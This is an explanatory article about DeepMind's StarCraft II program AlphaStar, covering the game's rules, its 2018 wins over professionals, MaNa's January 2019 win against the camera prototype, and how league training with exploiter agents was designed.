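# Human wins against AlphaStar in StarCraft II

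## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and the ten games it won first

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which two players each build an economy and an army and try to destroy the other. DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence company in London, made the program. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. The stronger of the two, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, won a live exhibition game against a newer prototype in January 2019. Later that year, ranked players won 29 of 90 anonymous online games against the final version.

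That final version still rated above 99.8% of ranked players. To understand how people beat AlphaStar, readers need to know some of the game's rules and which version was playing. Between public appearances, DeepMind changed what the program could see, how fast it could act and how long it trained.

### How the game works

A player begins with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, combat units and research into better weapons. One base's minerals keep about sixteen workers fully busy, and beyond that each extra worker adds less. A player who wants a bigger income therefore has to build and defend a second base and then a third. Both players act at the same time, and the game clock advances about 22 times a second. A typical game lasts around ten minutes, though some run to an hour.

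A player loses when they have no buildings left. The losing player usually resigns before then, but the rule occasionally decides a game. In what players call a base trade, the two armies bypass each other and attack the undefended bases, and whoever destroys all of the opponent's buildings first wins. The AlphaStar agents of January 2019 could not resign.

A "fog of war" hides everything on the map outside the sight range of a player's own units and buildings, so each player has to scout by sending units out to look. Scouting matters because no army is best against every other, and a player who hasn't scouted may be building the wrong one. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing the program, compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because every plan can be beaten by some other plan.

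StarCraft II has three races, Terran, Zerg and Protoss, each with its own workers, buildings and troops. That makes six possible match-ups. According to The Escapist, a games magazine, most professionals stick to one race because they must learn to fight all three anyway and would rather learn to manage only one.

Players divide the game's skills into macro and micro. Macro is running the economy, which includes deciding how many workers and bases to have, what to build and when. Micro is controlling individual units in a battle, and good micro can save a fight that looks lost because a player is outnumbered. Both require actions, and players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Professionals exceed 300, according to Scientific American. Many of those actions are redundant, so the game also reports effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves them out.

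Protoss is the most important race here, and seven of its units and buildings come up repeatedly. The stalker is a fast ground unit that can shoot targets on the ground and in the air. With an upgrade it can also blink, or teleport a short distance, so a player with fast hands can pull a damaged stalker out of range just before it dies. The immortal is slower and much heavier. It is the usual answer to a mass of stalkers, but it cannot shoot flying units. The warp prism is a flying transport that can drop units into a base and pick them up again, so a player can use it to raid a base with two immortals and leave whenever defenders arrive. Oracles are fast flyers that kill workers in seconds. Phoenixes are flyers that hunt other flyers, including warp prisms and oracles, and they can also lift a ground unit into the air, which takes it out of the fight for a while. The observer is a small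 flying scout that the enemy cannot target without a detector, and it is itself a detector. The photon cannon is a fixed gun that players normally build to protect a base. Building cannons beside the enemy's base very early in the game is called a cannon rush.

### Ratings and leagues

Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, runs an online matchmaking service, Battle.net, where anyone can play ranked games. Players call the ranked system the ladder. It gives each of them a match making rating, or MMR, and pairs people whose ratings are close. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper on the final AlphaStar, set out Blizzard's model of what a rating means. When the system is as sure as it ever gets about both ratings, the chance that a player with rating r₁ beats one with rating r₂ is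 roughly

P(win) ≈ Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Equal ratings give an even chance. A lead of 200 points gives about 64%, and a lead of 568 gives about 84%. So even a clearly better player loses fairly often, which is worth remembering before reading a deep flaw into any single defeat.

The ratings sort players into seven leagues: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. Master covers roughly the top 2% of players. Grandmaster is limited to 200 players in each region, and the European server had about 90,000 ranked players in 2019. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the first professional to face AlphaStar, had an average rating of 6,336 over 200 recent matches, according to Battle.net.

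### What an AlphaStar agent does

An AlphaStar "agent" is one trained neural network. Its input is an overview map and a list of the units it can currently observe, with attributes such as type, position and health. It does not receive an image of the screen. Each action it outputs specifies the kind of action, out of several hundred; which of its units should carry it out; the target location or unit; and how long to wait before the next observation. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible choices at each step at about 10²⁶.

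The network carries a memory from step to step, so what a scout saw two minutes ago can still affect what the agent builds now. It does not search ahead as a chess program does, and it has no separate model of what the opponent knows. It handles hidden information only through behavior reinforced in training. It also has no mouse, so it never misclicks. People can spot a faint shimmer where a cloaked unit is moving, but early agents had no equivalent. DeepMind later added an input that marks the spot.

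Every agent starts as a network that DeepMind trained to imitate people by predicting the next action in anonymised replays of their games. In January 2019, DeepMind reported that this network alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, which it put at about the level of a Gold league player. The training set for the final version was larger and better documented. Its networks trained on 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, then on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. They averaged a ladder rating of 3,699, better than 84% of ranked players, before playing any games against other agents. They also copied people's bad habits, such as repeating a move order several times for no reason.

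The agents then improved through league training, in which each played against a growing pool of current and past agents and updated its network based on whether it won.

### The December games

TLO played AlphaStar on 12 December 2018, and MaNa, his teammate on the professional team Team Liquid, played it on 19 December. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst LE, because the agents had learned only that matchup on that map. The games used an already old version of StarCraft II (4.6.2). DeepMind did not make the matches public until 24 January 2019, when it broadcast replays on a live stream.

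For each series, DeepMind picked five agents from its training league, aiming for the set that would be hardest to exploit, and used a different one in each game, so neither man faced the same opponent twice. The agents tended to build different units. In a normal match, a professional who loses the first game has learned something about his opponent, but here much of that knowledge was no use in the next game.

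TLO had a further handicap because he is a professional Zerg player but played Protoss in the match. He practised about a hundred games as Protoss to prepare. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) reports that he estimated his Protoss play was below professional level but probably still in the top percentile of players. DeepMind rated him a Grandmaster-level Protoss player. The two descriptions are compatible, and on either one the 5–0 result did not prove that AlphaStar could beat a professional playing his usual race.

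The winning play in that series struck people as strange. In one game, according to notes the pseudonymous writer gwern took during the broadcast, the agent survived TLO's attacks on its workers and then won with an assault off a single base. Another game was won with carriers, which are large, expensive warships, and a third with a huge number of disruptors, slow units that fire a delayed explosive charge and sometimes blew up the agent's own troops. The games site PCGamesN reported that agents also broke with custom by repeatedly attacking up ramps, where the defender has the advantage of height, failing to wall off the entrance to their base early on, and building far more workers than usual. TLO said afterwards that nearly everyone he had practised against used standard openings, and that his inexperience with Protoss showed when the agents did not.

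MaNa was a harder test. He is a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind counted among the ten strongest Protoss players, though Vice's *DeepMind's 'StarCraft' Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* cites a ranking site that had him twelfth among Protoss players and 38th overall. The agents he played had also improved. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, reports that they won 94% of their games inside the league against the agents that had played TLO.

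Two of MaNa's five defeats are well documented. The second game was decided by a late fight in which AlphaStar brought its army into MaNa's base. It kept its units bunched, concentrated fire on the weakest targets and lifted some of MaNa's troops off the ground so that they could not shoot. Once most of the defenders were dead, it sent units to attack the workers. Korzekwa measured both players' actions per minute (APM) over five-second periods of that game. MaNa peaked at 615 APM near the start, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM during the fighting, when nearly every action had an effect.

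In the famous fourth game, the agent massed stalkers with blink, while MaNa built about eight immortals, which should normally have won easily. When he marched out, the agent split its stalkers into groups and attacked from three sides at once. On each side it moved stalkers in to fire and blinked damaged ones away before they died. The immortals died without accomplishing much. "That's not human," said Kevin "RotterdaM" van der Kooi, one of the commentators and a strong Protoss player himself. In the fifth game the agent changed strategy and put up production buildings close to MaNa's base to attack from there.

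MaNa credited AlphaStar's wins to its unit control. He said it came out ahead whenever the two sides had about the same number of units, and he could recall few moments when a big strategic decision settled things. He thought its worst trait was that it stuck to basic units and hardly ever moved on to more advanced ones. He also blamed himself for building too much defence. Early in the games, he would see many of the buildings that produce basic troops and expect an all-out attack within the minute, but the agent always kept an economy behind its attacks and could carry on if they failed.

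DeepMind took a different view and credited "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" rather than fast clicking or the wide view of the map. The replays fit MaNa's account better, at least in the games people have studied closely. But control probably doesn't explain everything. An agent with poor macro would never have had the stalkers to control, and no earlier StarCraft program had come near beating a top professional's economy game after game. There was a long dispute over how far AlphaStar's control exceeded human ability and how that affects the result.

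### Three versions, three sets of limits

The December agents, the camera prototype that MaNa beat in January, and AlphaStar Final (the fully trained version from later in 2019) share a name and a basic design, but they differ in almost everything that affects whether a match is fair.

| | December agents | Camera prototype | AlphaStar Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public games | 10 wins over TLO and MaNa, December 2018 | 1 loss to MaNa, January 2019 | 90 ladder games, 2019 |
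| Vision | Full details of every unit outside the fog of war, anywhere on the map | On-screen information only; the agent must move a camera | Full details inside a movable camera view; owner, type and position of visible enemy units outside it |
| Action cap | 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30, 300 over 60 | Same January figures | 22 non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds |
| Reaction delay | About 350 ms on average | Same January figure | About 110 ms of lag, plus a wait between observations that averages 370 ms |
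| Races | Protoss against Protoss | Protoss against Protoss | All three, with a separate network for each |
| Maps | Catalyst LE | Catalyst LE | Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove, New Repugnancy |
| Training time | 14-day league; TLO's opponents came from about a week earlier | 7 days | 44 days |

DeepMind gave its January figures for speed and delay without separating the prototype from the December agents, so the table repeats them.

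The cap of 600 APM over five seconds allowed an agent fifty actions in that window, and the software discarded any beyond that. The caps over longer windows brought the average down to 300, but an agent didn't have to spread its actions evenly. It could act slowly while managing its economy and much faster in a battle, as it appears to have done in the second game against MaNa. Over the whole December series, AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM and MaNa 390. TLO's figure of 678 is inflated by the way his keys repeat. These averages are a poor guide to speed in combat. Korzekwa found that in the five games against MaNa, no winning agent's peak in combat was much below 500 APM, while professionals in tournament games mostly peaked between 200 and 350 when fighting.

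AlphaStar Final was limited to 22 actions in the same five seconds, fewer than half as many. The two caps use slightly different units, but AlphaStar Final's was clearly tighter. Neither cap matches the on-screen counter, because Blizzard's software counts some commands more than once, so an agent under a 600 cap could show well over 1,000. In the ladder games, the Protoss version of AlphaStar Final averaged 187 EPM to its human opponents' 165, but its highest reading was 587 and theirs was 1,814.

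Halving the cap on AlphaStar's actions made almost no difference to its strength in a test by Vinyals and colleagues. They used a reduced set-up, with one map, Protoss only and a shorter training run, and measured each agent on an internal rating scale. The agent was rated 1,540 with the normal cap, 1,536 with half the cap, 1,419 with a quarter and 1,392 with no cap. They guess that an agent with unlimited actions spends its training refining battle tactics and learns fewer strategies.

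Reaction time changed too, rising from 350 milliseconds in January to about 480 for AlphaStar Final, measured the same way. The January figure consisted of about 250 milliseconds between observations, 50 for the network to compute and 50 for messages to travel to the game and back. Most of AlphaStar Final's delay is a wait whose length the network sets, and it can last several seconds. If something unexpected happens during that wait, AlphaStar responds late.

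The December agents could also see more at once than a person can. They still had to scout, since the fog hid the same things from them as from a human player, but they had the exact state of everything visible anywhere on the map. A person sees only one screenful in detail and has to choose which. Not having to choose makes it far easier to control three groups of stalkers on three sides of an army. AlphaStar Final had to choose where to look, though its camera was less restrictive than a person's. It could select its own units wherever they were and aim at distant points more accurately than people can. TLO, who by then was advising DeepMind and is a co-author of the *Nature* paper, judged the arrangement fair. He said that AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once.

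The camera made the agents weaker. Among agents that had only imitated people, those without a camera beat the built-in Elite opponent in 96% of games and those with one in 87%. But in January DeepMind thought that further training had nearly closed the gap. It had trained two new agents side by side against the league, one with the old view and one with a camera. After seven days the camera agent was almost as strong as the other and had passed 7,000 MMR on the company's internal leaderboard. By Blizzard's formula, a player with that rating would beat someone at TLO's level almost nine times in ten. However, the rating came from games against other agents, and the first professional to play the camera prototype in public beat it.

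## MaNa's win over the camera prototype, January 2019

MaNa played the camera prototype in London on 24 January 2019, in the only live game of the broadcast in which DeepMind revealed its ten December wins. The game came at the end of the event, and TechSpot's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* puts its start at about two and a half hours into the stream. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reported that DeepMind had not been able to test the prototype against a professional beforehand. MaNa had lost 5–0 five weeks earlier. "This is going to be a revenge, I hope," he said before the game, according to Synced.

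### How the game went

The match-up and the map were the same as in December. The agent built stalkers and oracles and very little else. MaNa borrowed an idea from his earlier opponents and kept building workers long after a professional would normally stop. He said afterwards that he had tried this in only a few games, none of them against very good Protoss players, and that it worked out well here. The extra workers probably helped against the agent's early oracle attack, because a player with workers to spare loses less income to such a raid.

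The oracles still did enough damage to put AlphaStar ahead. MaNa sent a couple of units to raid in return, and the agent dealt with them. Viewers who wrote about the game that week agree that AlphaStar now had three bases to MaNa's two, a much better income and an army built with more resources, though perhaps not with the right units. One of them thought the first eight minutes were of professional standard and that a professional who took over AlphaStar's side at that point would have won easily. In his view the agent had no clear plan after about nine minutes. Those times are his estimates, but nobody seems to have disputed that AlphaStar opened strongly and then played an aimless middle game.

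MaNa tracked the agent's army with an observer. He used a warp prism to repeatedly drop immortals into AlphaStar's main base and lift them out again, and each time the agent brought its whole army of stalkers home. While this was happening, commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski said that MaNa could gain an advantage if he kept luring AlphaStar back, according to Synced. Artosis also remarked that the agent "either doesn't know or doesn't care about the observer".

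Either could be true. The agent could not have shot the observer without a detector, and DeepMind did not say whether the prototype received input marking the positions of cloaked units.

While AlphaStar's stalkers walked back and forth, MaNa built more immortals and researched better weapons. Viewers differ on whether he had one or two levels of upgrades by the end, but agree that AlphaStar had none. He then attacked with his whole army, and AlphaStar hesitated as he approached its second base. According to the discussion under gwern's notes on the broadcast, the commentators were asking where AlphaStar's units had gone, and gwern thought he saw a whole group walk past MaNa's army without doing anything. The stalkers that did fight lacked blink, without which they die very quickly to immortals. MaNa won the battle and the game.

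Synced says MaNa used stalkers to distract AlphaStar, which appears to be a mistake. In the other accounts, AlphaStar had the stalkers and MaNa had the immortals, and Artosis's line about stalkers "continually coming back and forth" makes sense as a description of AlphaStar's army.

### The decoy loop

MaNa and AlphaStar repeated one exchange throughout the middle of the game. While AlphaStar's stalkers were out on the map, MaNa flew a warp prism over the edge of its main base and dropped immortals, which threatened whatever was nearby. The entire stalker army returned to the base, and MaNa loaded the immortals and flew the prism back into the fog of war before the stalkers could trap it. With nothing left to chase, the stalkers set off again, and MaNa brought the prism back.

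In each cycle MaNa risked one transport and its passengers, and gained time. Every minute without a battle improved his chances, even though he had the smaller income and a player in that position usually falls further behind as a game goes on. He spent his resources on immortals and upgrades, which a player needs against a mass of stalkers, while AlphaStar built more of what it already had and queued a second oracle during the raids.

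AlphaStar protected its main base every time, as its stalkers came home and the raiders left. But these returns kept it from attacking. It had the bigger army for several minutes and couldn't use that advantage, because the army turned back whenever the transport appeared. The stalkers also had to travel farther than MaNa's prism, which only had to move just past the edge of the base and wait while they walked home and back out again.

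A good human player has several ways to respond to this. The simplest is to leave a few stalkers in the main base and attack with the rest. The stalkers left behind don't have to beat the immortals, only shoot at the prism, because killing it strands its passengers. At one point the agent's army had the prism cornered in the main base but, as a viewer pointed out, failed to split up and cut off its escape.

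AlphaStar could also have built a phoenix instead of its second oracle, since the same building makes both, and used it to shoot down the prism. Or it could have accepted some damage at home and attacked MaNa's base while part of his army was away in the prism. It had the larger army and an extra base, so it was better placed than he was to trade damage this way.

AlphaStar fell for the same trick four or five times in a row, when a person would normally have become suspicious. The network could not learn from the raids the way it learned in training, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, were fixed before the game began. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said in a Reddit question session after the broadcast that he would like future agents to adapt to new opponents instead of playing with frozen weights. AlphaStar does keep a memory during each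 game, so in principle it could have treated the fifth raid differently from the first. But training would have had to teach it that repeated raids call for a different response, and evidently it had not.

The agent's estimate of its chances while this was happening is unknown. DeepMind had published a display of the network's inner workings for one of the December games, including its running prediction of who would win. Someone at the question session asked for the same display for the game MaNa won, and Vinyals replied that the team had not looked at it yet. Explanations of why the stalkers kept turning back are therefore inferred from their movements.

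### What the players and developers said

MaNa took part in the same session and blamed the agent's choice of army more than its reaction to the drops. He wrote that AlphaStar's attachment to basic units, which he thought was its worst trait, had finally hurt it in the exhibition match. His explanation fits well with the viewers' talk of decoys. The raids gave MaNa time, but this helped him only because the agent did nothing useful in the meantime. If AlphaStar had used those minutes to move on to stronger units, MaNa's attack would have faced a very different army.

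TLO wrote that the agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, which is close to the decoy problem, and that they had more trouble than he expected doing several things at once. He also thought they were weak against force fields, temporary barriers that a Protoss unit can place across a path, and careless about ramps and narrow passages. Overall, he thought there were "a lot of things you can do to the agents to throw them off". He responded to people who thought MaNa had played badly by saying that it is very difficult to face an opponent that plays nothing like a human when you have no experience of it (Fortune, 2019).

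Silver said that MaNa had played an amazing game and seemed to have found and exploited a weakness, but that it was hard to say whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, the different opponents or something else. When another questioner called the agents brittle, he replied more firmly that many of them changed their armies a great deal in response to what they saw, and that the training had proved robust enough to counter ten different strategies from professional players.

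That defence is fair for the league in general, but it doesn't help the prototype much. Judging by the game, the prototype did not change its plan, even if other agents could.

In a later interview, Vinyals was more modest about the whole series. He said DeepMind could claim to have beaten a professional for the first time, but not to have built something superhuman, and that the agents were "absolutely not" impossible to beat. He noted that the professionals had not known what to expect in December, and that a close look at the games showed weaknesses, such as moments when AlphaStar had not scouted and would have been vulnerable to invisible units.

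### Was it the camera?

The press mostly attributed MaNa's win to the camera restriction. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* noted that AlphaStar lost as soon as one of its superhuman advantages was switched off. Engadget also linked the win to the new restriction. This explanation is natural because the agents with the wide view had won all ten of their games, while the agent without it had lost its only game.

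Liu, who rebuilt a small version of AlphaStar, takes the same view in his critical study *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (2021). He writes that the prototype could not focus on the right part of the map and that MaNa's units deceived it. He adds that Blizzard's software did not support combining a camera with the direct commands AlphaStar used, so DeepMind must have built the camera itself, and outsiders could not tell how it worked until the *Nature* paper came out. This is a useful caution about how little anyone knew in January. But Liu relies on the defeat itself as evidence for his explanation of it.

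The camera probably made the game harder for the agent. Each camera movement uses up an action, and Vinyals said that a game with camera moves takes two to three times as many steps as one without, which gives the network a much longer history to keep track of. Korzekwa noticed that the prototype seemed less able than the December agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to divide its forces, as one would expect of a player that has to remember what is happening off screen. Some viewers also found its control of individual stalkers worse than before. An agent that has difficulty managing two groups may do better on average by keeping its army together, but if the army always stays together, an opponent can easily draw all of it from place to place.

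The camera explanation fits the drops less well. The agent responded to every drop, but mistakenly sent its entire army. A player short of attention would more often miss a raid or notice it late. One questioner told the developers that the whole army was following the prism back and forth as it slipped in and out of the fog, and that this looked more like a gap in understanding than a mechanical limit. The camera also hid less than people tend to assume. Vinyals said that with either interface the agent received a list of what it had built, so it did not have to look at its own base to know what was there.

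An agent with the wide view of the map, rather than a camera, had already made a similar mistake in one of the December games. According to a viewer, it used a phoenix to lift a stalker at the front of MaNa's advancing army, dropped it when the rest of the army came into view, and repeated this several times, wasting the energy that the ability uses. TLO's remark about large retreats from small raids may be further evidence that agents without a camera had this weakness, but he was talking about all the agents that he and MaNa had seen, so he may have had the live game in mind as well.

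DeepMind concluded that the wide view of the map, which it called the raw interface, did not explain the December wins. The two agents it had trained side by side, one with the camera and one without, had finished almost level on its internal leaderboard, above 7,000 MMR. DeepMind also calculated that the December agents had shifted their attention around the map about 30 times a minute, much as MaNa and TLO did, though they did not have to.

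The second argument is weak. An agent can average 30 shifts a minute and still, at a few moments, do what no person can, as one did in the three-sided stalker attack in MaNa's fourth game. The leaderboard is better evidence, but it measures how agents do against other agents. If none of them tried what MaNa tried, the camera agent could have had a serious weakness that didn't lower its rating.

The only other direct measurement of the camera's effect comes from the *Nature* paper, which tested imitation-only agents against the built-in Elite opponent. They won 87% of games with a camera and 96% without, so the camera roughly tripled their losses. Blizzard's rating formula would put the difference at about 350 points, though applying it to games against a built-in opponent is questionable. People who read the January chart estimated the gap between DeepMind's two trained agents at closer to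 200 points.

Neither figure is enough to explain the defeat. Suppose an agent with the wide view would have beaten MaNa 80% of the time. Losing 200 points would lower that to 69%, and losing 350 would lower it to 59%, so the prototype should still have been the favourite.

But these figures are averages over all kinds of games, and a camera might make little difference in most of them but hurt an agent badly when an opponent attacks in two places. Those agents had also done no reinforcement learning, so their results can't be used to tell how much of the handicap further training would have removed. The camera probably contributed to the loss, but it seems unlikely to have been the whole cause.

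### Training time, missing opponents and experience

The prototype had trained for seven days, half as long as the league that produced MaNa's December opponents. Korzekwa considers the shorter training and the camera the two most likely reasons for the loss. He notes that TLO's opponents had trained for about as long as the prototype and lost 94% of their league games against MaNa's, which suggests that a second week of training makes a very large difference.

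The comparison may make the argument look stronger than it is, because the prototype's seven days were not like the league's first seven. The early league agents could learn only from one another, while the prototype trained from the start against an existing league with strong opponents. That is presumably how it could pass 7,000 MMR in a week, when DeepMind's chart of the original league shows the agents that beat MaNa reaching nearly 7,000 only towards the end of the second week. If the leaderboard was accurate, the prototype was no weaker than those agents. Anyone who blames the short training for the loss therefore has to argue that the leaderboard overstated the prototype's strength against people, and explain what it failed to measure.

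The most likely answer is the kind of opponent the agent met in training. An agent learns to deal with a tactic by losing to it in training, so it can only learn to deal with tactics that other agents use. In his later interview, Vinyals listed dropping units into a base from the side among the things an agent needs to meet in training to be prepared for them, so the developers had drops in mind. But MaNa was repeatedly threatening a drop to hold AlphaStar's army in place while he prepared an attack that would come minutes later. To discover this plan, another agent would have to try both parts together and keep at it long enough to be rewarded with a win.

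The prototype's helplessness suggests that no agent had used this trick against it in training, or that agents had used it too rarely for the prototype to learn from it. A trick that reliably paralysed the opponent would have won many league games, and agents would then have been trained to resist it. Korzekwa, who had not seen the training games, thought it was hard to know whether the December agents shared the weakness, and equally hard to rule out that AlphaStar had been exploitable all along. He observes that players do not win professional tournaments by getting their opponents to repeat the same obvious mistake.

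At least one December agent could counter a warp prism. In the fifth game against MaNa, according to a viewer who had watched the replay several times, the agent's phoenix appeared on top of his prism and stopped him from using drops to hold off the attack. Each agent was a separate network, and what one had learned did not pass to the others. In January MaNa faced a single agent, which played one style that did not include phoenixes.

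MaNa's experience was the least discussed explanation for his win, and it deserves more weight. He could not have studied the prototype, but he thought all the agents approached the game in a similar way. He said their biggest advantage in December had been his ignorance, which led him to over-defend against attacks that were never all-or-nothing.

After the December match, MaNa told DeepMind that it had made him realise how much his game relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. He played differently in the live game in January. He built workers continuously, survived the oracles, stayed calm with two bases against three, and looked for something the agent would do badly. He found that the agent reacted in a way a human would not, and he exploited this.

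MaNa's experience can explain why he was able to look for a weakness, but not why the agent had such a large one. The causes also reinforce one another. A camera makes it harder to split an army, a short training run leaves less time to learn how, and opponents that never use decoys give an agent no reason to learn. It is impossible to tell from the game how much each cause contributed, because DeepMind had changed the view, the length of training and the agent at the same time, and MaNa had changed too.

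### What one game can settle

DeepMind's charts placed the prototype above MaNa. The size of the lead is uncertain, partly because the agent leaderboard and the human ladder rank different populations. Under Blizzard's formula, MaNa had a 36% chance of winning a single game if the lead was 200 points and a 19% chance if it was 500. Upsets of that size are common, so his win does not prove that the rating was wrong.

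A single win should still lower anyone's confidence in DeepMind's chart. MaNa would win 19% of games if the prototype were 500 points better than him, and 81% if it were 500 points worse, so his win favours the second possibility by about four to one. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now see a roughly 80% chance that MaNa was the stronger player. Someone who had trusted the chart completely would need to see more games, but no more were played.

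The contrast with December is even less conclusive than it looks. MaNa played six games against AlphaStar and won only the camera game. If all six had been equally hard for him, there would be a one in six chance that his single win came in that game. That is probably too likely a coincidence to conclude that the wide view was responsible for his five losses. It also doesn't support DeepMind's opposite conclusion that the view had nothing to do with them. DeepMind published that claim in the same post that reported the defeat, although AlphaStar had lost the only public test of it.

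The play in this game is much better evidence than the score, since one unlucky battle can decide a single game. The stalkers repeatedly turned back for the prism under similar conditions, and MaNa had time to notice the pattern and build a plan around it. This shows that the agent had a large weakness that a strong player could find within minutes of first facing the agent. The game doesn't show how many other agents had the same weakness or whether more training would have removed it.

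In its post, DeepMind wrote that professionals had always found it easy to beat StarCraft programs by inventing ways to provoke their mistakes. The weakness mattered to the company because it presented league training as a way to find the strategies least likely to go wrong, and MaNa had just beaten a league-trained agent by provoking its mistakes. DeepMind said it hoped to evaluate a fully trained camera agent in the near future.

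## How league training was meant to remove weaknesses

Self-play had worked well for chess and Go, but an agent trained only against itself can be strong on average and still lose to a particular plan, sometimes one it used to beat. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of agents to fix this, and redesigned the league between the January 2019 broadcast and the training of AlphaStar Final.

### Why self-play can go in circles

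In plain self-play, an agent trains against its latest version until it can beat it, then starts again against the improved version. As Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), a DeepMind paper, this method assumes that the game is transitive, meaning that every agent v has a single strength f(v) and the result of a game between v and w depends only on f(v) − f(w). In such a game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so every round of training is real progress.

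StarCraft II is only partly transitive. DeepMind illustrated this with three Protoss units. Stalkers beat void rays, which are flying warships, void rays beat immortals, and immortals beat stalkers. In self-play, an agent that favours stalkers will learn to build immortals to beat itself, then void rays to beat the immortals, then stalkers again. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the agent returns to where it started and may have forgotten how to handle armies it no longer meets.

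Reinforcement learning tends to favor strategies that are easier to improve, which makes the neglected ones look worse than they are. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them.

An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an even mixture of all its past versions. In theory, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this converges on a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. DeepMind found that it didn't produce strong StarCraft agents. One reason is that a good agent already beats most of its past versions nearly every time and learns little from playing them again.

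Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, another DeepMind paper, that even a ten-minute game of StarCraft allows cycles at least 2^36,000 strategies long. The proof uses odd strategies that signal their identity through their early moves and then win or lose on purpose, so nobody would meet them on the ladder. They expect cycles to be most common among middling strategies and rarer near the top, where skill matters more than style. If they are right, a training population has to cover many styles at first and fewer as its members improve, which is the best theoretical argument for a league.

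### The January league

DeepMind grew the league that produced the December agents by copying existing agents, freezing the originals and training the copies against the rest. The frozen agents stayed in the league as opponents, and after 14 days there were about 600 agents. According to Silver, an agent met each old competitor in proportion to how often that competitor beat it, so an agent that forgot how to beat an old opponent would play it more often.

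Each agent also had its own objective. One might have to beat a single rival, while another might have to beat a range of rivals and build more of a certain unit. Vinyals said after the broadcast that an ordinary agent received a reward of 1 for a win, but one agent received 2 if it had also built at least one disruptor. That probably explains why AlphaStar built so many disruptors in one of its wins against TLO.

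Early in training, agents favoured risky openings such as cannon rushes and quick attacks with dark templar, invisible Protoss soldiers. DeepMind reports that agents abandoned these openings as others in the league learned to beat them. Later agents built extra workers, or sacrificed two oracles to damage the opponent's economy.

At the end of training, DeepMind computed a Nash mixture over the league, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among its agents such that no agent in the league wins more than half its games against the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash mixture gives each move a probability of one third. The agents that TLO and MaNa faced came from the league's Nash mixture.

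A mixture of agents can be safe even when each agent is exploitable on its own. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random a third of the time is hard to exploit, but anyone who knows that rock is coming can win with paper. AlphaStar got some of this protection in the December series by changing agents after every game. But the mixture was safe only against agents in the league, because its probabilities were based on their results against one another and not on games against MaNa.

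### Main agents and exploiters

For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind wanted one network per race that was robust on its own. It restarted the league from agents that had only been trained to imitate people, and trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. During training, it saved almost 900 frozen copies, which Vinyals and colleagues call players.

Only three of the twelve, the main agents, were meant to be good against everyone. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by repeating one awkward strategy, without caring how well it would work against anyone else.

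| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all past players | Current main agents, or their past copies if the current ones are too strong | All past players |
| When it leaves a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
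| Reset to the supervised policy | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Main exploiters are trained to find flaws in the current main agents, while league exploiters are trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shares. When a frozen copy of an exploiter joins the league, the main agents have to keep playing it until they can beat it.

The resets stop exploiters from turning into extra main agents. An exploiter that kept its training would probably keep refining its first successful trick, while one that restarts from the supervised policy may find a different one. In *TStarBot-X*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) calculate from DeepMind's figures that a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days on average. A day was probably enough for more than a million games. Han and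 colleagues add that the league exploiters' ratings kept rising despite the resets, so a fresh exploiter could quickly become a serious opponent.

### Choosing opponents

A main agent spends 35% of its games on self-play, against the latest main agents of all three races, and 50% against past players, chosen by a rule that favours the difficult ones. The remaining 15% are against past main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters. If none of these opponents poses a threat, those games also go to self-play, raising its share to 50%.

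Vinyals and colleagues call the rule for choosing past players prioritized fictitious self-play. If agent A beats opponent B at rate x, then B gets the weight

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

and the probability of choosing B is its weight divided by the sum of all the opponents' weights. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, who rebuilt a small version from DeepMind's published pseudocode, use a squared weight for main agents, so p = 2.

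If the agent beats three past players in 90%, 60% and 30% of games, their weights with p = 2 are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.7² = 0.49. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.66, gives probabilities of about 1.5%, 24% and 74%. Fictitious self-play would give each player 33%.

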